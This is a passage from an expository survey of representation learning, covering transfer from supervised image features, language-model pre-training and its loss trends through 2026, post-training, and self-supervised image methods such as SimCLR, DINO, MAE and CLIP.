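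These gaps of 3 and 9 points can support two conclusions. Yang and colleagues attribute them to features that pre-training failed to supply. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, by Kirichenko and colleagues, presents the other conclusion, that the networks had evidently learned most of what they needed about the second image, even though the digit alone was almost enough to predict the label.

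Combining features from several networks gives better evidence that single networks miss some. Zhang and Bottou trained four ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet from different random starting weights and placed their features side by side. Yang and colleagues repeated this while keeping the total amount of training roughly fixed. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last two columns are for linear probes on iNaturalist (plant and animal photographs) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes).

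| Network | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 75.6 | 37.9 | 73.2 |
| One wider network with four times the weights | 77.6 | 37.3 | 72.7 |
| Four joined ResNet-50s | 78.2 | 46.6 | 78.2 |
| *Similar total training:* | | | |
| One ResNet-50, 450,000 steps | 78.4 | 33.7 | 71.0 |
| Four joined, 100,000 steps each | 78.3 | 42.9 | 76.8 |
| Five joined, 80,000 steps each | 77.8 | 46.2 | 77.1 |

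Joining the networks hardly changed ImageNet accuracy but raised accuracy on iNaturalist by about nine points. The separately trained networks must therefore have learned partly different features, which were interchangeable for ImageNet but not for other tasks. Widening a single network did not have this effect.

The comparison with similar total training is harder to interpret, because each of the joined networks trained for less time. Supervised features can become less transferable with longer training, so some of the gain may come from stopping early. Four joined networks also give the probe four times as many features as one ResNet-50, and using them takes more computation because every new picture has to pass through all four.

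### Attributes that networks keep anyway

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found that networks trained to tell men from women can also partly tell individuals apart, although the labels don't require it. They trained networks on simple labels, then used a classifier with two hidden layers to try to predict other attributes from each network's last hidden layer. These attributes had little or no statistical correlation with the labels.

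| Trained to predict | Attribute read from the features | Accuracy | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from a face | Which person | 33.7% | 1.4% |
| Gender, from a face | Race | 62.2% | 42.5% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Type of scene | 31.0% | 1.4% |
| Score of a written review | Author | 33.1% | 15.9% |

Networks trained on faces of only one race gave almost the same result for race, between 60.8% and 62.0%. Song and Shmatikov call this "overlearning" and consider it a privacy threat, because someone who receives only a network's features could recover attributes the network was never meant to reveal.

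The scene result is weaker evidence than the others, because that network started from ImageNet weights and may have learned about scenes during that earlier training. The table also uses guessing as its baseline, whereas Belinkov recommends comparing with the features of an untrained network. The baseline matters in the two-digit experiment, where a probe on the network trained on the left digit identified the right digit 68% of the time, far above the 10% expected from guessing but well below the 84% from random weights.

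A network's random starting weights can preserve information that the training task does not require. In *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues analysed a two-layer network after one step of gradient descent. Its features consist mainly of a random part left over from the starting weights and a learned part that follows the directions separating the training classes. If two new inputs differ only in other directions, only the random part can distinguish them. In their experiments with photographs, adding training classes related to the new classes improved the features, while adding unrelated classes did not.

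Song and Shmatikov also reused the early layers of the gender network to identify people, with only 2% to 10% as many pictures as in the original training. The resulting network was 7 to 15 percentage points more accurate than one trained from scratch. Leftover randomness does not explain this gain, because training from scratch also starts from random weights. A similar test on medical records showed no consistent gain. Song and Shmatikov suggest that varied training data force a network to learn more general features. In support, they found that a gender network trained on faces of 500 people had moved further from its random starting point than one trained on the same number of pictures of 50 people.

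### Removing the last layers after training

Earlier layers may still hold information that the last layer discards. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) measured collapse in different layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with more collapse tended to give worse probe accuracy on four other datasets (a correlation of −0.60). These layers also tended to be better at flagging unfamiliar pictures (a correlation of 0.77), because tight clusters make it easier to see that a new picture belongs to none of them.

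In *Revisiting the Transferability of Supervised Pretraining*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021) traced the loss to the network's last stage. They trained ResNet-50 on 652 ImageNet classes, mostly living things, then fitted linear probes to classify the other 348, which are man-made objects. In the first four of the network's five stages, features learned from labels gave higher accuracy than those from three self-supervised methods. In the fifth stage, next to the classifier, their accuracy dropped, while accuracy kept rising with BYOL, a self-supervised method that trains the network to match two views of a picture.

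BYOL has a small extra network, called a projector, between the last stage and the loss, and users discard it after training. When Wang and colleagues removed the projector from BYOL's training, its probe accuracy fell from 62.3% to 39.0%. They then added one to supervised training, with the classifier on top of it:

| Training on labels | Without projector | With projector |
|---|---|---|
| Man-made objects, 100 passes through the data | 55.9% | 63.1% |
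| Man-made objects, 300 passes | 54.4% | 64.1% |
| Average of 12 datasets, linear probe | 75.9% | 81.7% |
| Average of 12 datasets, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples | 70.5% | 71.7% |
| Object detection on COCO, average precision after fine-tuning | 40.1 | 40.7 |

The projector can discard variation within classes, so the layers below it keep more of that variation. Longer training made the features less transferable without a projector and slightly more transferable with one. Supervised training with a projector also beat BYOL on the man-made objects. Much of the apparent advantage of learning without labels therefore came from the network's design. The gains were much smaller after fine-tuning, as they were when Kornblith and colleagues varied the loss.

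### Finer labels

Another remedy is to make the label depend on more features. ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, has roughly 21,000 classes, so its labels carry up to about 14 bits, compared with 10 for ordinary ImageNet. In *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023), Hong, Cui and colleagues pre-trained a network on ImageNet-21k with labels at different levels of detail, then fine-tuned it on ordinary ImageNet. Merging the labels into about 1,000 groups gave hardly better results than training on ordinary ImageNet alone, despite about ten times as many photographs. The most detailed labels gave the best result.

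*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024), by Hong, Cui and colleagues, explained this with a theorem about a two-layer network. Suppose that most cats and dogs differ in the shape of their ears, and that each breed also has rarer features of its own. A network trained only on the labels "cat" and "dog" learns the ears well but still fails on a substantial share of hard pictures, such as a close-up of fur. A network trained on breed labels has to learn the rarer features too, and so makes few errors on hard pictures. The proof assumes that the labels are correct and that the target task depends on the same features. In experiments on iNaturalist, finer labels helped only when the classes formed a meaningful hierarchy and matched the target task.

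In an earlier experiment by Huh and colleagues, 127 broad classes kept most of ImageNet's transfer benefit. That result fits this account if broad labels are enough for the easy pictures. *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues, 2022) reached a related conclusion using information theory and more than a million human annotations of images. It found that simple class labels work well when there are plenty of examples, but that richer annotations are more valuable when there are few or when the new data differ from the training data.

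### Pre-training on the same data without labels

Training on labels sometimes fails to teach a network a feature at all. Ido Amos and colleagues showed in 2024 that some networks classify much better if they first learn to fill in hidden parts of the same inputs they will later classify. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (Coser, Zollo and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the result without additional data. Accuracy rose from 50% to 72% on small photographs presented as sequences of pixels, from 65% to 89% on text, and from 67% to 85% on PathFinder, a test of whether a line connects two points.

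The networks were transformers, in which each position in a sequence takes a weighted average of information from all positions. The network has to learn these weights, which are called attention. Networks trained on labels alone apparently learned very little about how to set them. When Coser and colleagues froze the parameters that control attention at random values, accuracy stayed the same on three of five tasks, rose slightly on the photographs, and fell only on PathFinder.

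In a one-layer network for the photographs, copying from a pre-trained network only the parameters that determine the attention weights raised accuracy from 49% to 61%, as much as copying the whole network did. Copying everything else raised it only to 50%.

Training on labels can miss a useful attention pattern. If two positions with contents A and B divide their attention equally, both outputs are (A + B)/2. If each position instead gives 60% of its attention to itself, the outputs are 0.6A + 0.4B and 0.4A + 0.6B, but their average is still (A + B)/2. A classifier that uses only the average gets the same input in both cases, so the label provides no gradient towards the new pattern. A loss that compares each output with the content of its own position differs between the two cases. Coser and colleagues prove this for a whole class of patterns, and prove a similar result for positions that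 cannot attend to themselves.

The proof applies when attention starts out equal and does not depend on the input, and when the classifier averages over positions. It shows one obstacle, and there may be others. In the experiments, pre-training produced attention that favoured nearby positions. Without pre-training, building in this preference by hand raised accuracy on the photographs to at most 60% and did not help on PathFinder.

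Erhan and colleagues had also used the same digits for pre-training and fine-tuning, and concluded that pre-training mainly improved accuracy on new examples. In the transformers, it often raised accuracy on the training examples too, which suggests that training on labels alone had optimised them poorly. Pre-training on a different task's data sometimes helped, so part of the benefit came from a better starting point for attention rather than from features specific to the target task. The full procedure took about three times as much computation as training on labels alone, but on the photographs, ten passes of pre-training instead of 200 were enough for a large gain.

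## Predicting text, 2017 to 2026

A model trained to predict the next word gets a label at every word of a sentence, compared with one label per photograph in ImageNet. Nobody has to supply these labels, because each one is the next word in the text.

### The next word as a label

A language model gives every text a probability. If the words are x₁ to x_T, the chain rule of probability breaks this into a product:

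P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂|x₁) · P(x₃|x₁, x₂) ⋯ P(x_T|x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The chain rule factors P(x) exactly into the probability of each word given the words before it, so a network that predicts these probabilities is a complete model of P(x), the goal of unsupervised learning. Predicting each factor is also a supervised problem of the form P(y|x), with the text so far as the input and the next word as the label. Like an image classifier, the network has a linear classifier on top of φ(x), which here scores every possible next word.

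Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to score such a model using the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model gives "really" a probability of 0.01, "like" 0.3 and "chocolate" 0.05. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 4.61, 1.20 and 3.00, and their average, 2.94, is the loss, or log-perplexity. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity, about 19, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely words.

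Real models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each label could carry up to 15.6 bits. A page of 500 tokens supplied about 500 labels.

The argument for transfer therefore applies to predicting text, which is a very rich source task. Completing "The capital of France is" requires knowledge of geography, and completing "She had two apples and bought three more, so now she has" requires arithmetic. In multitask learning terms, the source tasks are diverse, although nobody can calculate how diverse they are for either text or photographs.

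Text also suffers less from the problem that weakened models of pixels, which is that an image's class accounts for only about 0.002% of its bits. A good character-level model in 2017 needed 1.12 bits per character, or about 1,120 bits for a 1,000-character review. Whether the review is favourable accounts for at most one of those bits, or 0.09%, which is about 40 times the class's share of an image.

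### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever introduced that model in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). It is a recurrent network that reads one character at a time and carries forward a state of 4,096 numbers. They trained it only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, which took a month on four graphics processors.

They then froze the network and fitted a linear classifier to separate favourable from unfavourable reviews, using a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. One unit received far more weight than the others. On film reviews from IMDB, a threshold on this unit alone gave 92.3% accuracy, and a classifier using all 4,096 units gave 92.9%. The best earlier method, which used both labelled and unlabelled reviews, had reached 94.1%.

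The researchers needed labelled examples to find the sentiment unit, as with the cat unit of 2011. The sentiment unit was a much better detector than the cat unit, and the researchers also tested whether the network used it. When generating new reviews, the network wrote favourable ones if they fixed the unit at a positive value and complaints if they fixed it at a negative value. Belinkov finds this kind of evidence of use missing from probes.

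For one concept, a feature was both useful for another task and easy to interpret. The other 4,095 units had no such clear interpretation, and what researchers have since found inside larger language models is more complicated. Radford and colleagues also stressed that the result depended heavily on the training text. They did not expect a model trained on romance and fantasy novels to encode the exact sentiment of a product review.

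### From fine-tuning to prompting

In 2018 two models showed that pre-training on text helped with a wide range of language tasks. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, described GPT-1, a transformer trained to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books. OpenAI then fine-tuned the whole network separately for each task, such as answering questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

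Google's BERT, by Devlin, Chang and colleagues, came a few months later. It hides some of the tokens in a passage and predicts them from the tokens on both sides, so each feature can draw on the whole passage. Because these predictions do not form a chain-rule product, BERT does not directly provide a probability for a whole text.

Radford, Wu and colleagues dropped the fine-tuning with GPT-2, which they described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). They trained it on 8 million web pages and gave it tasks as text to continue. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" after an article, because people on the internet put that abbreviation before a short version of a long post. Brown, Mann and colleagues described GPT-3, which was about a hundred times larger, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Users could put worked examples of a task in the prompt,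 and GPT-3 would continue the pattern without any change to its weights.

Each paper contains a comparison that changes one thing and keeps the rest of the set-up the same:

| Model | What changed | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | Pre-training | Average score over several language tasks | 59.9 | 74.7 |
| BERT | Access to words on both sides | Answering questions about a passage | 77.8 | 87.9 |
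| GPT-2 | "TL;DR:" after the article | Overlap with human summaries | 15.0 | 21.4 |
| GPT-3 | Worked examples in the prompt | Trivia questions, per cent correct | 64.3 | 71.2 |

The GPT-2 result is weaker than it looks, because three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0. The hint clearly changed what the model did, but the summaries were poor. GPT-3 could compete with fine-tuned models. On SuperGLUE, a set of difficult language tasks, it averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task, compared with 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. On one of those tasks, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing.

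Prompting lets a network transfer to a new task without the new classifier that a linear probe needs for each target label z. The prompt expresses z as a word, so the network can estimate P(z|x) with the classifier it already uses to predict the next word.

### Why predicting words helps with other labels

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) starts from the observation that many classification tasks can be rewritten as sentence completion. For example, one can classify a film review by adding "This film was" to the end and looking at the model's probabilities for the next word. Words such as "great" should be more likely if the review is favourable.

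Suppose that only four words can follow. The probabilities below are made up:

| Next word | Favourable review | Unfavourable review | Review that is 80% likely to be favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| fun | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| dull | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| awful | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The last column is a mixture of the other two. For "great", it is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.41. If "great" and "fun" have a weight of +1 and "dull" and "awful" a weight of −1, the weighted sum of the word probabilities is 0.6 for a favourable review, −0.6 for an unfavourable one and 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 for the uncertain one. Since 0.36 lies 80% of the way from −0.6 to 0.6, a linear function of the word probabilities recovers the probability of the label exactly.

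Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, proves a general version of this for hidden words. Chiang assumes that the label causes both the hidden word and the text around it. This is the anticausal case, where Schölkopf and colleagues expected unlabelled data to help. Under this assumption, the probabilities of the hidden word determine the probability of each label if the labels' word distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

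With two classes, this requires only that the classes make different words likely. With three, it can fail. If "mixed" reviews gave each of the four words a probability halfway between the favourable and unfavourable columns, a review that was certainly mixed would look the same as one equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. A label that doesn't affect the next word, such as whether the reviewer saw the film at home, can't be read from these probabilities, though it might be readable after a different prompt.

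The network's own features come into this because of how it computes probabilities. Each word w has a list of weights u_w, and the logarithm of its probability is u_wᵀφ(x) minus a term that is the same for every word. Subtracting one word from another removes that term:

log P(great|x) − log P(awful|x) = (u_great − u_awful)ᵀφ(x)

The right-hand side is a linear probe on φ(x). A network that predicts these two words well must therefore have a direction in its features that separates reviews likely to end in "great" from those likely to end in "awful".

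No model knows the true probabilities, so Saunshi and colleagues also worked out how much an imperfect model loses. Let ε be the model's excess loss, the amount by which its log-perplexity exceeds the lowest possible. Let B be the largest weight in the classifier, and let γ_T measure how well the pre-training text covers the target task (if every text in the task is at least a hundredth as common in pre-training as in the task, γ_T is 0.01). For common classification losses, using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones then adds at most

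√(2B²ε/γ_T)

The proof has two steps. First, an error in the word probabilities can change the classifier's score by at most B times the total error. Second, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the total error to the square root of twice the excess loss on that text. With B = 1 and γ_T = 0.01, an overall excess loss ε of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.45, which is too weak to be useful, while an ε of 0.00001 gives 0.045. Nobody knows ε for a real model, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on human text. The theorem explains why better prediction should help with such tasks, but it can't be used to forecast a score.

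Chiang gives another reason why pre-training can help when labels are misleading. Suppose one word in a text is a spurious feature, while the context fully determines the label. A classifier trained on labels alone tends to rely on the word. If the network first learns to predict that word from its context, the prediction is at least as informative about the label as the word, and just as easy to use. In a toy experiment where the word alone gave about 96% accuracy and the context had 500 possible values, a two-layer network needed an average of 1,953 training steps to become fully accurate from labels alone, and 857 after pre-training. When the word predicted the label poorly, pre-training made no clear difference.

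### Pre-training loss up to 2026

The leading models are still based on the same objective. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the many other methods in modern AI as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. The article reports the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured before any later training, on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training.

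Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Because the loss is an average logarithm, the typical probability a model gave the correct token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and at a rate of about 17% a year in the second.

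The size of the change depends on how one draws the trend lines. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimates range from four to ten times. The loss of Anthropic's models, measured on different text, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. Newer models may simply have trained on more code, although the kind of text made little difference to the results of a study of open models described below.

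gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the timing arose because OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and several increases in scale within a few months. If so, the sharp bend reflects OpenAI's schedule more than a new way of learning. Either way, the old objective was still yielding improvements.

### What later training adds

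A model trained only to predict text continues whatever it is given, so it may answer a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further. Keller and Eisenmann describe instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of instructions and good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. Developers also train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering. On mathematics and programming problems, a program can often check the answer and supply the reward without human ratings.

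Log-perplexity makes it possible to separate the two contributions, at least roughly. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pre-training loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, used to make the point:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
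|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had more pre-training than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. OpenAI trained o3 to reason, and it scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. These are single pairs of models that also differed in other ways, but the larger gain came without any real improvement in predicting text. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that nearly all the progress in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 must have come from later training and the shift to reasoning, because OpenAI's loss hardly changed over that period.

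Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers a broader sample of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear function of the base model's log-perplexity and the release date accounted for 90% of the variance in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At a fixed log-perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that rate (52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%) did not depend on better prediction.

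Ivanov's figure does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the release date stands in for everything that changed over those 18 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, and written reasoning steps all arrived within a few months of each other. One of Epoch AI's four measures showed no acceleration at that time. It came from a test that allows a model only five attempts at a program and no outside tools.

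Later training still depends on what the model can already do. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, raised a pre-trained model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. But such training can reinforce a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts would have about ten correct solutions to learn from after 1,000 attempts, while a network with random weights would almost never produce any.

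Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested whether reinforcement learning added new abilities or made existing ones more reliable. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more of the problems when given hundreds of attempts at each.

A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 500 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

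Liu and colleagues reached a different result in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts they gave it. The two results are compatible if short training mostly selects among things the model can already do and longer training builds on them. Raschka summarizes pre-training as supplying the knowledge and later training as giving access to it, which fits the first study better than *ProRL*.

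### Whether text counts as unlabelled

Nobody labeled the web pages that GPT-3 learned from, so its pre-training was unsupervised in the usual sense. Keller and Eisenmann also call next-token prediction an unsupervised objective that uses "vast amounts of unlabeled data". In 2018, Graves and Ranzato had complained that nobody could say which later tasks an unsupervised network should prepare for. Two years later, GPT-3, which was trained to predict text, could attempt dozens of tasks that nobody had chosen in advance, which is close to what researchers had hoped for.

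The case against calling text prediction unsupervised is that people wrote the text. A reviewer writes "awful" because the reviewer has the concept of a bad film, so the word works much like a label. The completion argument depends on this, since it works only if the words people choose vary with the thing to be predicted. Some training text is even closer to labelled data. "TL;DR:" prompts a summary because internet users had written many summaries after it, and the GPT-2 paper includes examples from its training text in which somebody quotes a French phrase and then translates it. If captions count as weak supervision for CLIP, the last line of a review arguably counts as supervision for the rest.

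Much of this disagreement is about what unsupervised learning was supposed to achieve. If the goal was to get general features without paying annotators, text models had met it by 2020. But text is a poor test of whether a system can form concepts such as "human" or "cat" by observing the world, because the concepts are already in the data. A language model with a feature for sentiment, for example, may have learned it from people who already had the concept. Text models therefore can't be used for Sutskever's YouTube test, or to settle whether the hope that Christiano discussed, of human-like concepts emerging from raw data, was justified.

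Predicting a sequence can produce useful features even when no human wrote the sequence, as work on proteins shows. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are about 20 common kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. Rives, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Biological structure and function emerge from scaling unsupervised learning to 250 million protein sequences*, trained a transformer to fill in hidden amino acids, much as BERT fills in hidden words. Linear probes on its features could then predict how parts of the chain fold, although the transformer was trained only on sequences. Unlike photographs and video, however, proteins and text already come as strings of discrete symbols.

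## Learning from images and video without labels, 2018 to 2026

A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but an image model can't list one for every possible image patch. A patch of 16 by 16 colour pixels holds 768 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are more than 10^1,800 different patches, and most of the differences between them are unimportant. Until about 2018, researchers avoided this problem by training networks on puzzles, such as colouring in grey photographs, telling which way up a picture was, or putting shuffled patches back in order. The methods that replaced these puzzles train a network either to produce matching features for different views of a picture or to predict a hidden part of it.

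Several of these methods have a trivial solution, in which the network gives every picture the same features. Two views of one photograph then always match, and the features of a hidden patch are easy to predict. Researchers call this collapse, and much of each method's design serves to prevent it.

### Contrastive learning

Early contrastive methods treated every photograph as a class of its own, as Scardecchia recounts in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025). On ImageNet that gives 1.28 million classes, so each "label" carries about 20 bits, twice as many as the usual label. SimCLR, a Google method from 2020, made the idea simpler:

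1. Make two views of each photograph in a batch by cropping it at random, flipping it, changing its colours and blurring it.
2. Compute a representation r of every view with the same network.
3. For each view i, measure how similar its representation is to that of its partner j and to those of views of other photographs. The similarity s is usually the cosine of the angle between them.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss.

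The loss for view i, known as InfoNCE, is

−log [ exp(s_ij/τ) / Σₖ exp(s_ik/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all the candidates, including the partner. This is the ordinary loss of a classifier that has to pick the partner out of a line-up. The temperature τ sets how much a small difference in similarity counts.

Suppose the partner has a similarity of 0.9 and the two other candidate photographs have 0.3 and 0.1. With τ = 0.5, the three exponentials are 6.05, 1.82 and 1.22, so the partner gets a probability of 6.05/9.09 = 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. With τ = 0.1, the same similarities give the partner a probability of 0.997.

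If the network collapses, all three similarities are 1, so the partner's probability is ⅓ at any temperature and the loss rises to log 3 ≈ 1.10. The other photographs in the batch therefore make collapse a bad solution.

The choice of views determines what the features leave out. If training changes colours at random, the network does better by ignoring colour, which is harmless for recognising dogs but not for judging whether a tomato is ripe. Scardecchia describes a partial collapse with the same cause, in which strong changes to the views make the encoder insensitive to a property and some feature dimensions become redundant. SimCLR's remedy was a projector, and Wang, Tang and colleagues later added a similar one to supervised training.

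### Self-distillation

DINO, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2021, needs no other photographs to contrast with. It trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, and the teacher is a running average of the student's own past weights. After each step,

teacher weights ← λ · teacher weights + (1 − λ) · student weights

with λ close to 1. For each photograph, DINO takes two large crops and several small ones. The teacher processes only the large crops, while the student processes all of them. Both networks output a list of scores, which a softmax turns into probabilities over categories that nobody has defined. Training changes the student so that its probabilities for one crop match the teacher's for a different crop. A small crop of an ear must therefore produce the same output as a large crop of the whole dog.

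Student and teacher would agree perfectly if both gave every picture the same scores. DINO counters this with two operations on the teacher's scores:

- *Centering* subtracts the average scores over recent pictures. If the teacher gave every picture the scores (5, 0, 0), the average would soon be (5, 0, 0) too, and the subtraction would leave zeros. One category therefore cannot win for every picture.
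- *Sharpening* divides the scores by a low temperature before the softmax. Without it, centering could leave every picture with equal probabilities. Centered scores of (0.1, 0, −0.1) give the leading category a probability of 92% at a temperature of 0.04, but 67% at the student's higher temperature of 0.1. The student must therefore exaggerate whatever small differences between pictures exist.

Training a network against a moving average of itself works well in practice, but it isn't guaranteed to prevent collapse. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) notes that this method does not in general minimise any well-defined quantity, so the theory of why it avoids collapse remains limited.

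### Masked prediction

A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides most of a picture's patches, encodes the rest, and has a second network fill in the hidden pixels. Its loss is the average squared error over the set M of hidden patches:

(1/|M|) Σᵢ ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

Collapse is not a danger here, because the targets are real pixels, and a network that produced the same features for every picture could not reproduce them. However, much of the loss concerns texture, a disadvantage that also held back earlier models of pixels.

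I-JEPA, from Meta, predicts features instead of pixels. A teacher encodes the whole picture, the student encodes only the visible patches, and a predictor estimates the teacher's features at the hidden positions. The teacher can drop details that are impossible to predict. But because the targets are learned, collapse is possible again. Like DINO, I-JEPA relies on a moving-average teacher to avoid it.

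The quality of the learned features depends heavily on which parts of the image are hidden. *PhiJEPA* (Yamada and Tsai, 2026) divided each picture into 196 patches and gave the student network 49 of them, from which it had to predict a solid block of 81 hidden patches and 17 scattered ones. A linear probe on the resulting features reached 72.1% accuracy on ImageNet. Replacing the block with 81 scattered patches reduced accuracy to 50.2%, presumably because a lone hidden patch is easy to predict from its neighbours without identifying what the picture shows.

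### Comparing the objectives on the same data

Published results for these methods are hard to compare because developers trained them on different data for different lengths of time. In *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*, Englert and Dubbelman (2026) trained each method with the same encoder design on the same videos for 80,000 updates. They used single frames for image methods and short clips for video methods, then froze the networks and trained small heads for each task. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ImageNet and for estimating how the camera turned between frames. Segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, is scored out of 100 by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes.

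| Training method | What it predicts | ImageNet | Segmentation (ADE20K) | Camera rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | teacher's output for another view, and hidden features | 62.2 | 25.0 | 45.2 |
| I-JEPA | hidden features | 48.3 | 14.3 | 39.0 |
| MAE | hidden pixels | 42.7 | 10.2 | 86.2 |
| V-JEPA (video) | hidden features | 39.8 | 6.8 | 83.8 |
| Video MAE | hidden pixels | 23.6 | 4.4 | 90.7 |

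DINOv2, the successor to DINO, was best at recognising things, and the video version of MAE was best at tracking points and judging camera movement, so neither set of features is more general than the other. This makes sense if learned targets can leave out exact positions while pixel targets cannot. A single network trained with both objectives recognised things slightly better than DINOv2 alone (62.7% on ImageNet) and kept much of the video MAE's ability to judge camera rotation (81.6%), but its point tracking fell to about DINOv2's level.

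The ranking depends on the amount of training compute. Englert and Dubbelman used at most 224 processor-hours per run, against about 22,000 for the original DINOv2, and MAE keeps improving over very long training. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) compares networks trained much longer on ImageNet, and there MAE beats I-JEPA on the same segmentation task, by 24.7 to 19.3 with a linear probe. It is therefore not settled whether predicting features works better than predicting pixels for still images.

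### Captions as the rival signal

CLIP applies the contrastive loss to photographs paired with their captions. One network encodes the picture, another encodes the text, and the loss trains them to match each picture with its own caption among those in the batch. The other captions prevent collapse, as other photographs do in SimCLR. A user can then classify a picture without further training by writing a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and choosing the one whose encoding is closest to the picture's.

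Training on images paired with text is weak supervision. Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder, both CLIP-style models from 2025, were trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs. For several years, such models had the best general-purpose image features.

The chart below compares the three kinds of training over time. It shows the best ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, of a linear classifier on frozen features among the models published each year. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) collected the results in *DINOv3*.

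| Year | Labels | Captions | Images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 89.0 (ViT-G) | | |
| 2023 | 89.5 (ViT-22B) | | |
| 2024 | | 87.9 (EVA-CLIP, AIMv2) | 87.3 (DINOv2) |
| 2025 | | 89.3 (Perception Encoder) | 88.4 (DINOv3) |

The supervised networks learned from Google's private collection of 3 to 4 billion labelled images, and their developers used a slightly different test procedure, so small differences from the other columns mean little. Networks trained on labels and networks trained on captions have both levelled off at a little over 89% accuracy on ImageNet. Networks trained on images alone came within a percentage point of that in 2025, so ImageNet is no longer a good test for comparing the leading encoders.

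### DINOv3

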